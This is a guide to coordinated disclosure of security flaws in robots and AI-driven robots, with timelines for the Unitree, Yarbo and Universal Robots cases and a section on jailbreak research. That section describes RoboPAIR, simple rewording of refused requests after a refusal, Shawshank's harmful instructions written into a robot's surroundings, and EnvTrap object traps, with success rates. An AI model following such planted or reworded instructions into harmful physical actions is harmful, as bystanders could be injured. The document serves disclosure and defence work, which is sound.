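Researchers often report an attack success rate for flaws in AI models without a severity score, but the rate doesn't show how much harm a successful attack does. An attack that makes a vacuum cleaner bump into a chair 95 per cent of the time is less serious than one that drives a mower over a person 5 per cent of the time.

The rate also depends on which stage the researcher counts. Liu and colleagues define separate rates for planning and execution. Over N runs, with G as the attacker's goal:

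Planning rate = (runs in which the plan meets G) ÷ N

Execution rate = (runs in which the final physical state meets G) ÷ N

They want researchers to report both. Even the execution rate is only as informative as the goal used to score the attack. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), like *AttackVLA*, counts an attack as successful whenever the robot fails its task. The patch scored 100 per cent on that measure in simulation, but a failed task may hurt nobody. *ANNIE* (2025) counts a success when the robot breaks a safety rule, for example by moving its arm into a restricted area. This is a closer measure of danger, but breaking a safety rule doesn't necessarily injure anyone.

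An attack can also cause damage without achieving its goal. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) therefore counts physical incidents separately, including objects that fall more than 10 centimetres and bystander objects that move more than 5 centimetres or tilt more than 45 degrees. If one of these objects were a pan of hot oil, the incident count would matter more than whether the attack achieved its goal.

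*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) found a similar gap in software agents. One defence cut the attack success rate to zero, but when the researchers graded each run by the agent's most serious action, one run (2 per cent) still reached level 4 on a scale where the highest recorded result was level 6.

### Describing the physical consequence

Since none of these ratings reliably covers injury, a report to the manufacturer should describe the physical consequence in plain words next to the score. Four facts are usually enough. The table lists them for the Yarbo mower as Makris found it, before the company's repairs.

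| What to describe | Yarbo mower |
|---|---|
| Mass, speed and tools | 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), on treads, with blades when the mowing unit is attached; top speed still to add |
| Nearness to people | Private gardens, where owners, children and pets may be within reach |
| Number reachable at once | More than 11,000 machines, through one shared password |
| Whether a person can stop it | Uncertain, because Makris says an attacker can override the emergency stop remotely |

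A rating should use the mass and speed an attacker can reach, which may exceed the normal settings. Mass and speed determine the energy of a collision. A 15-kilogram robot moving at 1 metre per second carries 7.5 joules, while a 60-kilogram one at 4 metres per second carries 480. CVE-2025-35027 has one score for machines ranging from a small robot dog to humanoids, so a report on such a flaw should describe each model separately. The report should also mention tools separately, because a blade or a hot pan can injure someone at very low energy.

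Nearness depends on where the machine normally works and whether anything keeps people away from it. A fence that the attacked computer can unlock shouldn't count as protection.

The number of machines an attacker can reach at once can reverse a ranking based on success rates. An attack that works on 5 per cent of 11,000 mowers takes over about 550, while a printed sign that works 95 per cent of the time may affect only the vehicle in front of it. The CVSS access value can be misleading because the Unitree flaw gets a lower score for needing an attacker nearby, even though it can spread from robot to robot. CVSS version 4.0 has a supplemental value for attacks that spread automatically, but it doesn't change the score.

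CERT/CC's wording is a useful guide for the last question. It separates cases where an ordinary operator can stop the machine easily, only with full attention, or not at all. The answer should also cover bystanders, who may not know where the stop button is.

Researchers should say which of the four facts they measured, which they took from the manufacturer's specifications and which they inferred. If they don't know one, they should write "unknown" so that nobody mistakes the missing value for a zero, which is how RVSS would count it.

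## Reporting to the manufacturer and setting a publication date

Once researchers can describe a flaw and its physical effect, they have to report it to someone who can repair it. ISO/IEC 29147, an international standard last revised in 2018, covers how manufacturers should receive such reports and publish advisories about the flaws. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the repair work inside the company. Both are written for manufacturers, but researchers can follow the same sequence when they report a flaw.

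VicOne's sequence of reproducing a flaw, assigning it an ID number, fixing it and publishing it follows ISO/IEC 29147. For robots, it also helps to find the right contact at the start and to retest the fix before anyone publishes the flaw.

### From first contact to publication

A manufacturer's security contact can be hard to find. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, a joint guide with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British bodies, advises organisations to publish a policy on how researchers can report a flaw and what they can expect. Some robot makers have done this only recently. Makris couldn't find a security contact at Yarbo in April 2026, and Yarbo's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* (2026) took effect on 9 May, two days after he published. AgiBot's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*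 (2026), covering the Shanghai company's humanoids and other robots, followed in September. If a company has no policy, the researcher can look for a file called security.txt on its website, try an address beginning "security@" or ask a coordinator.

Researchers should read the manufacturer's conditions before sending a report. UBTECH, another Chinese humanoid maker, asks them in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* to confirm that they have told nobody outside the company about the flaw. Someone who has already informed a coordinator or the model provider can't truthfully confirm this. DJI pays bounties only to researchers who keep to a non-disclosure agreement, which tightly restricts publication. Anyone who wants to publish has to settle whether they can before accepting the money.

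The first message needs only the product, the kind of harm and a request for a secure channel, so that the technical details don't end up in a customer support inbox. VicOne takes reports by email encrypted with PGP, which lets anyone lock a message with the recipient's public key so that only the recipient can open it. AgiBot encourages encryption where it has published a key, but also accepts anonymous reports and reports sent by less secure routes.

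Next the manufacturer tries to reproduce the flaw, often on newer firmware than the researcher used. With a robot, this means testing on hardware, and the engineer running the test may never have seen the attack. The researcher should therefore explain in the report how the robot is likely to move and how they kept people out of its way. If the manufacturer can confirm the flaw with the motors disconnected, the researcher should recommend that.

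In VicOne's sequence, the CVE identifier comes before the fix. A numbering body can reserve the identifier while the details stay private. Leaving the reservation until the last week risks confusion over which flaw an update fixes.

Repairs can also be harder to deliver than to write. If a flaw weakens the update channel, the manufacturer may have to send the repair through that same channel. *CVE-2026-1442* describes a weakness in how Unitree protects its update files, which could let an attacker alter an update that a robot would then accept. The weakness appears to affect all of the company's current products.

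A retest should check both that the original attack no longer works and that the underlying fault is gone. It should also cover the machine's ordinary behaviour, because an update that closes a security flaw can create a new danger, for example by slowing the machine's response to an obstacle. The manufacturer and the researcher then publish, ideally on the same day, and name the affected and repaired versions.

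### What to add when the machine moves

The flaw's physical effect belongs in the first paragraph of the report to the manufacturer. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme warning that an attacker could disable collision detection on a Unitree G1, which weighs about 90 pounds and could then run into a child. A standard technical summary of the same flaw, such as "code execution with full privileges", would be accurate, but a manager deciding whether to call in engineers at the weekend may not see the danger from that summary alone.

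The report should also propose a measure owners can take immediately, such as switching off a wireless function, moving the robot to an isolated network, removing a blade or keeping people out of the room. The researcher should test the measure during an attack, because a setting in the phone app is useless if the attacker can change it back. The measure must also leave the robot in a safe position. For example, a standing humanoid could fall if its owner disconnected the battery.

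Robots vary more than office computers do, so the report should give the hardware revision, the firmware and AI model versions, the attachments and the surroundings. Alias Robotics argued in *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a 2019 forum discussion, that ordinary CVE entries give too little information to reproduce robot flaws. It proposed that each report come with a container, a packaged copy of the software in which others can rerun the attack. This saves an engineer a lot of setup, but a container can't reproduce the weight of an arm or the grip of its hand.

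Several robot developers in the same discussion doubted that robots needed their own database. One said that cars, medical devices and factory equipment also move and run on vulnerable software, and wanted to reuse existing systems wherever possible. Another noticed that the new database listed the same defect up to a hundred times because many packages used the faulty function. Both objections are persuasive, and researchers can instead put the extra physical details in an advisory linked to a normal CVE record, where existing security tools will still find the flaw.

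### Coordinators and numbering bodies

Many researchers deal with the manufacturer directly. A coordinator is most useful when the manufacturer doesn't answer, when several companies share the faulty part, or when the two sides can't agree on a date. *An Overview of the Coordination Process* describes how CERT/CC's staff check a report, decide whether to take the case, contact the manufacturer and plan publication. They may turn down a valid report because the severity is low or they lack time. A robot flaw with a modest CVSS score could easily look unimportant at that stage, which is another reason to state the physical effect first.

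CISA often coordinates the disclosure of flaws in industrial equipment. CERT/CC runs VINCE, an online platform where the finder, the manufacturer and the coordinator can work on a case together.

CVE identifiers come from CVE Numbering Authorities, organisations authorised to assign them for particular products or fields. Some manufacturers assign identifiers to flaws in their own products, which is convenient but gives them a say in how the public record describes those flaws. Other authorities, including the security company VulnCheck and Spain's INCIBE, cover products from many companies.

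VicOne's research group, LAB R7, is a numbering authority for the physical AI products in its disclosure policy. The policy covers perception and decision-making, as well as simulators and digital twins where tampering could affect real safety decisions, which a general coordinator might not think to treat as dangerous. It excludes generic chips and cloud services unrelated to robotics. An attack that passes through a phone app, a cloud account and a robot may therefore need more than one numbering authority, and the researcher should ask LAB R7 whether it can take the whole case.

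### How long to wait

CERT/CC (2000) announced in October 2000 that it would publish every flaw reported to it after 45 days, whether or not a patch existed, and it still follows this rule. It may publish earlier or later in special circumstances, such as active attacks, unusually serious or trivial threats, or a flaw that requires a change to an established standard. CERT/CC aims to balance the public's need to know against the manufacturer's need for time.

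CERT/CC's documents differ slightly on when the disclosure period starts. Under the policy, it starts with the initial report, while under the guidance for researchers, it starts when CERT/CC first tries to contact the manufacturer. Researchers can avoid arguing about this by including a calendar date for publication in the first message.

Alias Robotics gave manufacturers 90 days before publishing a flaw, or less if a fix came sooner, and copied its policy's wording from Google's. It argued that most robot makers ignored security flaws completely and that a deadline would force quicker repairs. Alias sells robot security products, so it benefits when people worry about insecure robots, but later figures give its complaint some support. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that only 127 of the 255 robot flaws in the new public database (49.8 per cent) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with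 90 per cent of flaws in AI software. Some manufacturers may have fixed flaws without announcing it, so the true share could be higher.

According to CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*, 45 to 90 days is now the normal range, and both sides should treat a stated period as a starting point for negotiation. The *Disclosure Policy* of RCE Security, a security testing company, is stricter. The company publishes after 14 days if the manufacturer hasn't replied, because in its experience manufacturers that stay silent that long rarely answer. Those that do reply can get 45 days, or longer with good reasons. For a robot, two weeks without a reply is a sensible time to bring in a coordinator.

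Industrial manufacturers often want more time before publication, and with good reason, since a factory may install updates only during planned shutdowns and may have to recheck its safety functions afterwards. But Beckhoff's *Coordinated Disclosure*, from a German maker of industrial controls, asks for "sufficient time" without giving a number, which leaves the researcher nothing to plan around. A better agreement would name the next shutdown or the test that has to finish first, and set a date for reviewing progress.

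Medical equipment also needs careful testing, but the risk to patients can justify a faster warning. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance eases one reporting requirement for manufacturers that deal quickly with flaws posing an uncontrolled risk. Among other conditions, they must give customers interim protections within 30 days of learning of the flaw and provide a fix within 60.

Robot researchers could borrow the idea of separate dates. The manufacturer would warn owners as soon as they could safely protect themselves, and the researchers would publish the technical details once owners had had time to install the fix. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has delayed publishing details in a similar way since 2021. If a company fixes a flaw within the 90-day deadline, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing them. Attackers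 can also use an early warning to work out where to look, so it should describe the danger and the protective step without identifying the faulty component.

### The Unitree Go2, October 2025 to February 2026

*From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) gives an unusually full timeline for two flaws in the Go2 that could let an attacker run code with full privileges. Laflamme found them with Ruikai, founder of the security company Pwno, after the two bought a robot together. Unitree was still recovering from UniPwn, the Bluetooth flaw Makris and Finisterre had made public a month earlier.

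| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2025 | The pair found the first flaw, two days after the robot arrived. |
| 29–30 October | They wrote to Unitree, which answered the next day and asked them to try newer firmware. |
| 3 November | They sent evidence of a second flaw, which worked on the newer firmware. |
| 6–7 November | Someone passed their confidential report outside Unitree, and a link to it appeared on X. |
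| 10 and 18 November | Unitree reproduced the first flaw, then the second. |
| 19 November | Unitree opened an official disclosure programme. |
| 30 December | The pair sent a "60-day disclosure notice". Unitree reported one fix released and another in progress. |
| 20 February 2026 | VulnCheck reserved two CVE identifiers within hours, and the pair told Unitree when they would publish. |
| 24 February | Unitree released firmware V1.1.13. |
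| 26–27 February | Laflamme published. |

The exchange over firmware shows why testers have to check for the underlying fault when they retest. The newer version blocked the first attack by hiding the messages that the attack relied on. The pair found another way to reach the vulnerable code that same day. If they had reported only that the first attack no longer worked, Unitree might have closed the case.

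Laflamme and Ruikai had put the report on a private web page and given its tracked address only to Unitree. It leaked when a researcher at a Chinese security lab shared the link on X, apparently without knowing it was confidential. The pair took the page down, the researcher deleted the post, and the discussion moved from email to Telegram. Laflamme believes the post was an honest mistake but points out that the researcher should never have had the link. He does not say how it left Unitree.

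A tracked web address can show which copy leaked, but anyone who has the address can open the page. It would have been safer to send an encrypted file to named recipients and put the working attack in a separate file for the engineer who had to run it. Telegram was not an obvious improvement, since its ordinary chats lack the end-to-end encryption that would prevent the company from reading them.

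The pair kept the embargo for 16 weeks after the leak. This was defensible because the report was visible only briefly, no fix was ready, and Laflamme mentions no attacks. But they no longer knew who had read the report, and owners had no warning. It would have helped to agree at the outset on what would justify publishing earlier, such as a leaked working attack or a sign that someone was using it.

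The details were published about 120 days after first contact, later than both the 45-day and 90-day limits, but owners had only two or three days to install V1.1.13 first. Another month would have been much fairer to them, especially since Laflamme found Unitree's security team helpful and complained mainly that it was overstretched. The pair had tried to reserve CVE identifiers through another numbering authority on 5 January. If that had worked, they could have spent February settling the date.

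It is also unclear what Unitree had repaired by December, because Laflamme's entry for 30 December lists the finished and unfinished fixes under the same CVE identifier, and the pair did not retest. He expected the first flaw to stay open in the EDU version, which Unitree sells for research and teaching, because of what those customers need the robot to do. Those owners can't rely on an update, so they need to keep the robot on a network they control.

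New flaws in old firmware can still be published after a case closes. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-115995* (2026) lists another command injection flaw in Go2 versions 1.1.11.0 to 1.1.11.4, with a CVSS score of 9.4 and no known attacks. The entry appeared in October 2026, eight months after Unitree released V1.1.13.

### UniBLEed and the missing firmware version

Laflamme's next Unitree case, which he named UniBLEed, involved the G1 EDU humanoid. One flaw let an attacker on the robot's network take over the robot, and a separate chain of flaws let an attacker within Bluetooth range do the same. The Bluetooth attack relied on the secret keys that Unitree's cloud service gave out without checking ownership.

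Unitree repaired the cloud service first, between 1 July and 6 August 2026 according to the timeline that Paganini quotes. Laflamme had discovered the problem in May. Because the fix was in the cloud, it protected every robot without any action by the owners, but it could not take back keys that people had already obtained. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), someone with such a key, or with an account linked to the target robot, could still use the cloud-assisted route at the time of publication. A full retest would check whether the service had stopped giving out new keys and whether Unitree had replaced the old ones.

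On 6 August Unitree paid Laflamme $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the network attack, although the network flaw has the higher severity score. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* gives the network flaw 8.7, while VulnCheck gives the Bluetooth flaw 7.7 because it is more complex to exploit. Unitree may have paid more for the Bluetooth attack because it could spread from robot to robot, or because it took more work to find.

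Laflamme published on 27 August, when nobody had confirmed which firmware version contained the fixes. Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reported on 2 September that Unitree had prepared patches for most of the problems but had not said whether they had been released to the public. According to a later update from Laflamme, reported by Modern Robotics & A.I., Unitree had released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. That version reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked it himself. His bounties eventually came to $6,700.

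The case for publishing in August is that the cloud repair had blocked the attack in the form Laflamme demonstrated, and owners could start protecting their robots. But the repair did not fix the network flaw, which did not depend on the cloud. If he had waited five more days, he could have named a firmware version. It is not clear from these accounts whether he knew the release was so close, and an indefinite wait would have been much harder to justify.

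Even after the release, owners could have trouble learning of it. VulnCheck's notices list versions up to 1.5.2 as affected but name no repaired version. Researchers should ask the numbering body to update the record when a fix comes out, since many owners will never see an update added later to a blog post.

### PolyScope and the official route

The disclosure of CVE-2026-8153 was more formal. Vera Mens of the security company Claroty found this command injection flaw in PolyScope 5, the software that runs robot arms made by the Danish company Universal Robots. Many of these arms work beside people. The flaw let anyone who could reach a certain network service take over the arm's controller without logging in. It was in conventional control software and did not involve an AI model.

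Universal Robots' *CVE-2026-8153* (2026) credits CISA and CERT/CC's VINCE platform with coordinating the case. The advisory, dated 11 May, names the fixed version, 5.25.1. It says customers who can't update immediately can put the robot behind a firewall, turn off the service if they don't need it, or limit access to trusted computers. CISA's *ICSA-26-134-17* (2026) followed three days later and reported no known attacks. Within a week, owners could therefore find a fix, a stopgap and an independent notice, which was more than G1 owners had in August.

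The official route still produced a mistake in the update instructions. The CVE record came out on 8 May, and its first version, preserved in Lutra Security's *Command injection in Dashboard Server interface* (2026), contained instructions to update to 5.21.1 or later, even though its list of affected versions correctly ran up to 5.25.1. Factory staff running 5.22 could have concluded from the instructions that they were safe. GCVE's *Command injection in Dashboard Server interface* (2026) shows the corrected text, with an update dated 11 May. Someone outside the manufacturer should compare the version numbers in every notice before the first one is published.

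Both advisories were also weak on physical danger, concentrating on code execution without describing what the arm might do to a worker. In SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes Industrial Robot Fleets to Hacking*, Mens said that control of a single arm "may pose hazards to humans" and that an attacker might go on to take over a whole fleet. She also qualified the manufacturer's reassurance that company firewalls normally keep these robots off the internet. Factory networks often have few internal barriers, so an attacker who gets in anywhere may be able to reach the robots.

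Neither advisory gives the date of Mens's first report. The notices appeared close together, but outsiders can't tell how long customers had been exposed, so the case doesn't show whether official coordination is faster than Laflamme's direct approach.

Universal Robots had handled an earlier case very differently, according to the company that found the flaws. Alias Robotics (2020) wrote that Universal Robots had given no security response in more than 100 days and had tried to discredit Alias's work. When the 90-day deadline passed on 31 March 2020, Alias announced a week of publications about flaws in Universal Robots' products. Universal Robots' parent group has since become a CVE Numbering Authority (*Teradyne Robotics underscores commitment to cybersecurity with CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) status*). Researchers now report to Universal Robots through an online form, receive a tracking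 number and deal with a named person, though they get no bounty. Universal Robots' *Coordinated Disclosure* also invites reports of "safety concerns", which helps researchers whose finding doesn't fit the usual definition of a security flaw. Public pressure in 2020 may have contributed to these changes, but customers and new laws also gave the company reasons to make them.

### Laws that start a clock for the manufacturer

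An embargo does not override the manufacturer's legal duties. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report certain flaws since 11 September 2026. Chinese rules in force since 1 September 2021 impose a wider reporting duty and also restrict what researchers may publish.

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | The manufacturer learns that a malicious actor has used the flaw | The manufacturer learns of a flaw in its product |
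| Deadline | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a fuller notice | Two days |
| Who receives the report | A national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| Publishing before a fix | The act does not forbid researchers from doing so | Generally forbidden without official assessment |

Under the EU act, the manufacturer must file a final report within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and, where necessary, how to protect themselves. The 24-hour and 72-hour deadlines also apply to severe security incidents, such as a break-in at the servers that distribute updates. IntervalZero, whose software controls industrial machines, includes these deadlines in its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* procedure and promises to coordinate disclosure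 dates with the national team.

The reporting duties cover products already on the market, including those that foreign companies sell in the EU. Starting in December 2027, manufacturers must also have a disclosure policy and a contact address. The act excludes cars and medical devices that have their own EU rules.

An ordinary report from a researcher does not trigger the EU deadline. The act requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used the flaw without the owner's permission before the deadline applies, and its preamble excludes flaws found through good-faith testing. A demonstration on the researcher's own robots wouldn't count, but a log showing that a stranger had taken over a customer's robot probably would. Researchers who see signs of an attack should put them at the top of the report, with the time they found them, because the manufacturer may have only a day to respond.

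The Chinese duty applies even if nobody has exploited the flaw. A foreign researcher who reports one to a Chinese robot maker should expect the ministry to learn about it within two days. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, found that the ministry shares such reports with bodies connected to China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. Dozens of security specialists raised a similar worry about the EU in a 2023 open letter, warning that a government store of unfixed flaws would attract spies. The final EU act lets a national team delay passing on a report in exceptional circumstances, and its narrower trigger should mean that fewer unfixed flaws enter the system.

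The two sets of rules conflict most clearly for researchers in China. Chinese rules forbid them to give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's manufacturer. Someone in Shanghai could therefore report a PolyScope flaw to Universal Robots but could not safely send the details to CERT/CC or a foreign numbering authority. They also could not promise to publish after 45 days if no patch existed. The Chinese rules also ban releasing tools made specifically to exploit a flaw, and they require anyone who publishes a flaw to provide a fix or protective measures at the same time.

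A Chinese manufacturer that sells robots in Europe may also face a conflict. If criminals attack its robots, EU law gives it 24 hours to warn European authorities, perhaps before the Chinese ministry has assessed the flaw. China's ban on sharing details abroad appears among the rules for people who find and publish flaws, so it may not cover a report that the manufacturer is legally required to make. But the wording is unclear, and a day is too short to get legal advice, so the company needs that advice before an attack happens.

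International research teams should decide before they start who will hold the details of any flaw and who will send the report. If only a member in China has the details, the team may not be able to lawfully use a foreign coordinator. If a member outside China reports to a Chinese manufacturer, the team should assume the Chinese government will learn of the flaw well before the embargo ends.

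## Reporting jailbreaks and other flaws in the AI model

The ordinary reporting process works best when one company owns the faulty part, can repair it and can name the version that contains the fix. Flaws in an AI model rarely meet these conditions. The model provider trains the model, but the manufacturer decides which movements it can trigger, so both may need to make changes. The same attack often works on models from other providers. A fix usually makes the attack succeed less often but doesn't rule it out, so repeating the attack once doesn't show whether the fix worked.

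### RoboPAIR

The best-known early case is RoboPAIR, one of the jailbreak methods that Wang and colleagues later used to compare guardrails. Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, 2024) built it from PAIR, an automated method for jailbreaking chatbots in which one language model writes a request, the target model replies, and a third model scores the reply from 1 to 10 for how close it comes to a successful jailbreak. The first model then uses the score to revise its request.

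Against robots, PAIR tended to produce stories about harmful acts or code that called functions the robot didn't have. RoboPAIR gives the attacking model a list of the robot's functions and adds a fourth model, which scores whether the robot could run the code. The search runs for at most ten rounds.

The team had a different level of access to each of its three targets:

- Dolphins is a driving model from NVIDIA. Anyone can download it, so the team had full access.
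- The Jackal is a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics, here with a planner based on GPT-4o. The team knew the planner's design and instructions but couldn't alter the robot's lower-level controls.
- The Unitree Go2 was a closed system that the team could only talk to.

For each target, the team chose seven harmful tasks, such as driving through a crowded pedestrian crossing or blocking an emergency exit, and tried each method five times per task. The table shows the number of successes out of 35 attempts.

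| Method | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Same request with fewer details, after a refusal | 35 | 32 | 34 |
| Request inside a fixed, hand-written template | 33 | 30 | 31 |
| PAIR | 9 | 5 | 17 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 | 35 | 35 |

The Go2 results are the most convincing because a jailbreak counted as successful only if the robot carried out the action. For Dolphins, a written plan was enough, and no vehicle moved.

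For anyone reporting a flaw, the second row matters more than the last. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics*, a survey from January 2026, notes that methods like RoboPAIR need a lot of computing and considerable access to the target. That is true of RoboPAIR, but leaving out a few details needs neither and worked almost as well. Robey himself asks whether algorithms like RoboPAIR are necessary. A report should begin with the simplest attack that works, because a company that received only RoboPAIR's elaborate prompts might block those and leave the system open to the simpler attack.

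The simple rewording also shows why retraining the model can't fully fix the problem. Without the harmful details, many of the requests are ordinary commands to walk or sit down. In the experiment, the refused request was still in the conversation, so a better model might have connected it to the reworded one. If an attacker started a new conversation, the refused request would be missing, and the robot would have to detect the danger from its surroundings.

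### Who could fix it, and who was told

Robey and colleagues argue that neither the model's provider nor the robot's manufacturer is well placed to retrain the model. The provider may see little reason to adapt a general model to one robot, and a manufacturer that reaches the model over the internet may lack the means to retrain it. They recommend physical safety filters, which set hard limits on what the robot can do and take account of its surroundings. Normally, only the manufacturer can build these filters into a commercial robot, so it should get a full report even when the fault seems to be in the model. The provider needs one too, because other customers may have connected the same model to other machines.

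Responsibility was divided differently in each of the three cases. NVIDIA could publish a safer version of Dolphins but couldn't change copies people had already downloaded. Clearpath made the Jackal and OpenAI made GPT-4o, but the planner that connected them was apparently an academic system, so its developers might have had to fix the flaw. With the Go2, the team couldn't be certain which model it had attacked. When asked, the robot replied that it used GPT-3.5, which was consistent with the robot's release date, but a model's answer about its own version is weak evidence. An OpenAI engineer trying to reproduce the flaw would have needed Unitree to confirm the version.

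Before publication, the team sent a draft of the paper to NVIDIA, Clearpath, Unitree and unnamed "leading AI companies", so it is unclear whether OpenAI, whose models ran in two of the three systems, received it. In the acknowledgements, the team thanks representatives of the three named companies for discussions that improved the paper. In the university's announcement, *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots*, Wojcik (2024) adds that Penn was working with the companies on testing their safety measures.

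Neither account gives the dates of the notices or the content of the replies, and neither mentions any change to a product. The team clearly notified the companies, and they seem to have engaged, but outsiders can't tell whether any robot became safer as a result. A short timeline like the one Laflamme published for the Go2 flaws he found would have shown this.

### Instructions planted in a room

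RoboPAIR's attacker has to speak or type to the robot. Li, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI*, studied an attacker who can only leave text where the robot will see it. Using the household simulator AI2-THOR, they added short instructions to the robot's camera images as if someone had written them on a wall, a table, the floor or the camera lens. An automated system, Shawshank, wrote each instruction and suggested where to put it. The tests covered 3,957 combinations of a harmful task and a scene.

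| Model | Attack success rate (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 75 |
| GPT-4o | 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 56 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 32 |
| GLM-4.5 | 30 |
| Claude 3.5 | 21 |

In the main comparison, an undisguised harmful instruction worked 29 per cent of the time when the model received it directly and 57 per cent of the time when it appeared as writing in the room. The models' safety training seems to have covered requests from users better than writing on walls. Two existing defences helped only a little. One cut Shawshank's success rate from 75 per cent to 52 per cent, and the other cut it to 65 per cent.

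The results are good evidence that models from several providers share a weakness, but weaker evidence about which provider has the safest model. Shawshank used other Qwen models to write and refine its instructions, which may partly explain why Qwen3-VL did worst. GPT-4o judged whether each attack had succeeded, and the tests used no physical robot.

Li and colleagues notified all the affected model providers, gave them 45 days before publication, and were still waiting for replies when they wrote the paper. They don't mention notifying any robot manufacturers, which is understandable because the simulation involved no commercial robot. But manufacturers that build on these models needed the warning too, and researchers have no list of them. A provider knows its own paying customers, so researchers should ask it to pass the warning on. Nobody has a full list of the manufacturers using a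 model that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-VL2.

CERT/CC uses the 45-day period for ordinary flaws, but with a flaw in an AI model it is hard to say what the provider should have finished by the last day. A provider that cut the attack's success rate from 59 to 30 per cent could truthfully say it had improved the model, even though a sign on the wall would still work almost one time in three. Researchers should therefore propose a target rate, a way of measuring it and a publication date in their first message.

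### Hazards without a hostile message

An attacker may not need any text. In *EnvTrap*, Liu, Lei and colleagues (2026) left the robot's instructions and software unchanged and only moved objects already in the room. Suppose a robot has to clear a desk, and someone has balanced a heavy object on the book it will pick up first. When the robot removes the book, the object falls. For each trap, the team also made a control scene by putting the same objects in a harmless arrangement.

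On physical robots, three vision-language-action models caused a hazardous outcome in 82.4 per cent of 420 trials with a trap, compared with 1.2 per cent in the control scenes. The controls show that the robots weren't simply confused by moved objects. The team added a second model that predicts the result of each action and blocks the dangerous ones. This guard cut the rate to 19.5 per cent and hardly changed how often the robots completed ordinary tasks safely (59.0 per cent before, 58.3 after). But when an obstacle stood in the robot's path, the guarded robots still caused hazardous outcomes in 35 to 50 per cent of trials, depending on the model.

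Liu and colleagues do not report notifying the developers of the models or any manufacturer. Even short advance notice would have let companies using these models try the guard before the attack became public, though the researchers could argue that the weakness is too general to keep secret. A careless housemate could also set the same trap by accident, so the weakness is a safety defect as well as a security flaw, which strengthens the case for telling manufacturers.

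Their paper also compares nine studies on six features, including whether each used physical robots, but not on whether the researchers notified the affected companies. Adding that would be useful because readers currently have to search each paper for a sentence on disclosure and may not find one.

### How many trials show that a fix works

Suppose a company announces that it has fixed a jailbreak, and the researcher repeats all 35 of the original trials without a single success. If the attack's true success rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no success in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

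*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 35 trials, *p* is about 8 per cent. The attack could still work about one time in twelve. Turning the formula round gives the number of clean trials needed to show that the rate is below a chosen limit:

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*), rounded up

| Trials without a success | Highest true rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2 per cent |
| 59 | 5 per cent |
| 299 | 1 per cent |
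| 2,995 | 0.1 per cent |

Showing that the success rate is under 1 per cent therefore takes 299 trials with no successes. A plan that allows one success needs 473 trials, and the team must choose its plan before seeing the results. A short retest is also easy to pass by luck. If an attack still worked 5 per cent of the time after a fix, 35 trials would produce no successes about 17 per cent of the time.

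Because an attacker can keep trying, even 1 per cent may be too high for a robot that carries a blade.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent, and in practice they often aren't. On the Jackal, the hand-written template succeeded in all five trials of six tasks and in none of the five trials of the seventh. If repeats of a task always agree like this, 35 trials provide only as much information as seven, and even if no attack succeeds, the true success rate could be about 35 per cent. Li and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, so that they always chose the most probable next word. Showing a model at that setting the same sign in the same kitchen 299 times would be close to a single trial. A retest has to vary the tasks, the wording and the scenes.

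The retest also has to go beyond the attacks in the original report. A company can train its model to refuse the exact prompts it received, and the model would then get a perfect score on those prompts but have little protection against others. The researcher should search again for new attacks on the repaired system and test it on some tasks withheld from the company. Even then, the calculated success rate applies only to attacks like those in the test, and a new method could succeed much more often.

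At five minutes each, 299 trials on a physical robot would take about 25 hours, but most of them can run without the robot. Robey's team searched for its Go2 jailbreaks on a computer, using OpenAI's models with the robot's standing instructions, and then read the results aloud to the robot. A retest could similarly run hundreds of trials on the model's plans and fewer on the robot to check that its motors stay still when a plan is blocked. The researcher needs the exact model version and the current instructions, which the manufacturer should supply.

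When retesting, the researcher should also count how many ordinary commands the repaired robot refuses, because otherwise a robot that refuses everything would pass. Someone also has to repeat the test after each major update, because a provider can replace the model without changing the robot.

### One report for several companies

A researcher who finds a weakness in six models has to file up to six reports. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. The number of questions per system ranged from 7 to 53, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The study found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

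They also found that most forms have a field for the model's name but not for the other details developers said they need to fix a flaw. These are the model's version, how the user reached it (through a website, a programming interface or another company's product) and the location, since local laws differ. For a robot, the report should also list the firmware version and the functions that the model can call.

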